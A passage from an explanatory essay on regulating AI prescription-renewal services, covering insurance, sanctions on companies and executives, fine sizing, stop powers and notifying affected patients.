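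Insurance can supplement certification but is a poor replacement for it. An insurer may notice a rise in claims before the regulator does, and it can refuse to renew a policy until the company fixes the fault. A regulator could make these checks more useful by requiring insurers to share their test results and claims data.

### Disciplining a company

If the regulator suspends a prescribing service, its owners could sell the same software through a new firm, whereas a doctor who loses a licence can't easily start again under another name. Sanctions should therefore apply to the software and the people responsible as well as to the company. Cicero's earlier bill would help identify those people because it requires background checks on the medical director and anyone who owns at least 10% of the company.

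The bill also allows probation, restricted licences and fines. A fine has to be large enough to offset the chance that the company isn't caught. If skipping safety checks saves $1 million and the regulator detects this one time in ten, a fine below $10 million leaves the company better off on average. A small company may not be able to pay that much, so the regulator could require a larger deposit before the service opens.

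A regulator could also require the company to name an executive who has the power to stop the system. It could ban an executive who ignored warnings or concealed errors from running another such service. It shouldn't impose a ban for every wrong renewal, since even a well-run system will make some. The executive would replace part of what a professional provides, which is someone with a career to lose who can act before a patient is hurt.

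Medical boards can discipline doctors for careless work that injured nobody, and the regulator of an AI service needs the same power. When auditors discover a fault, the regulator should also require the operator to tell every patient affected. Otherwise Ruth might never learn that the renewal made her ill, and her injury would not appear in any court case or insurance claim.
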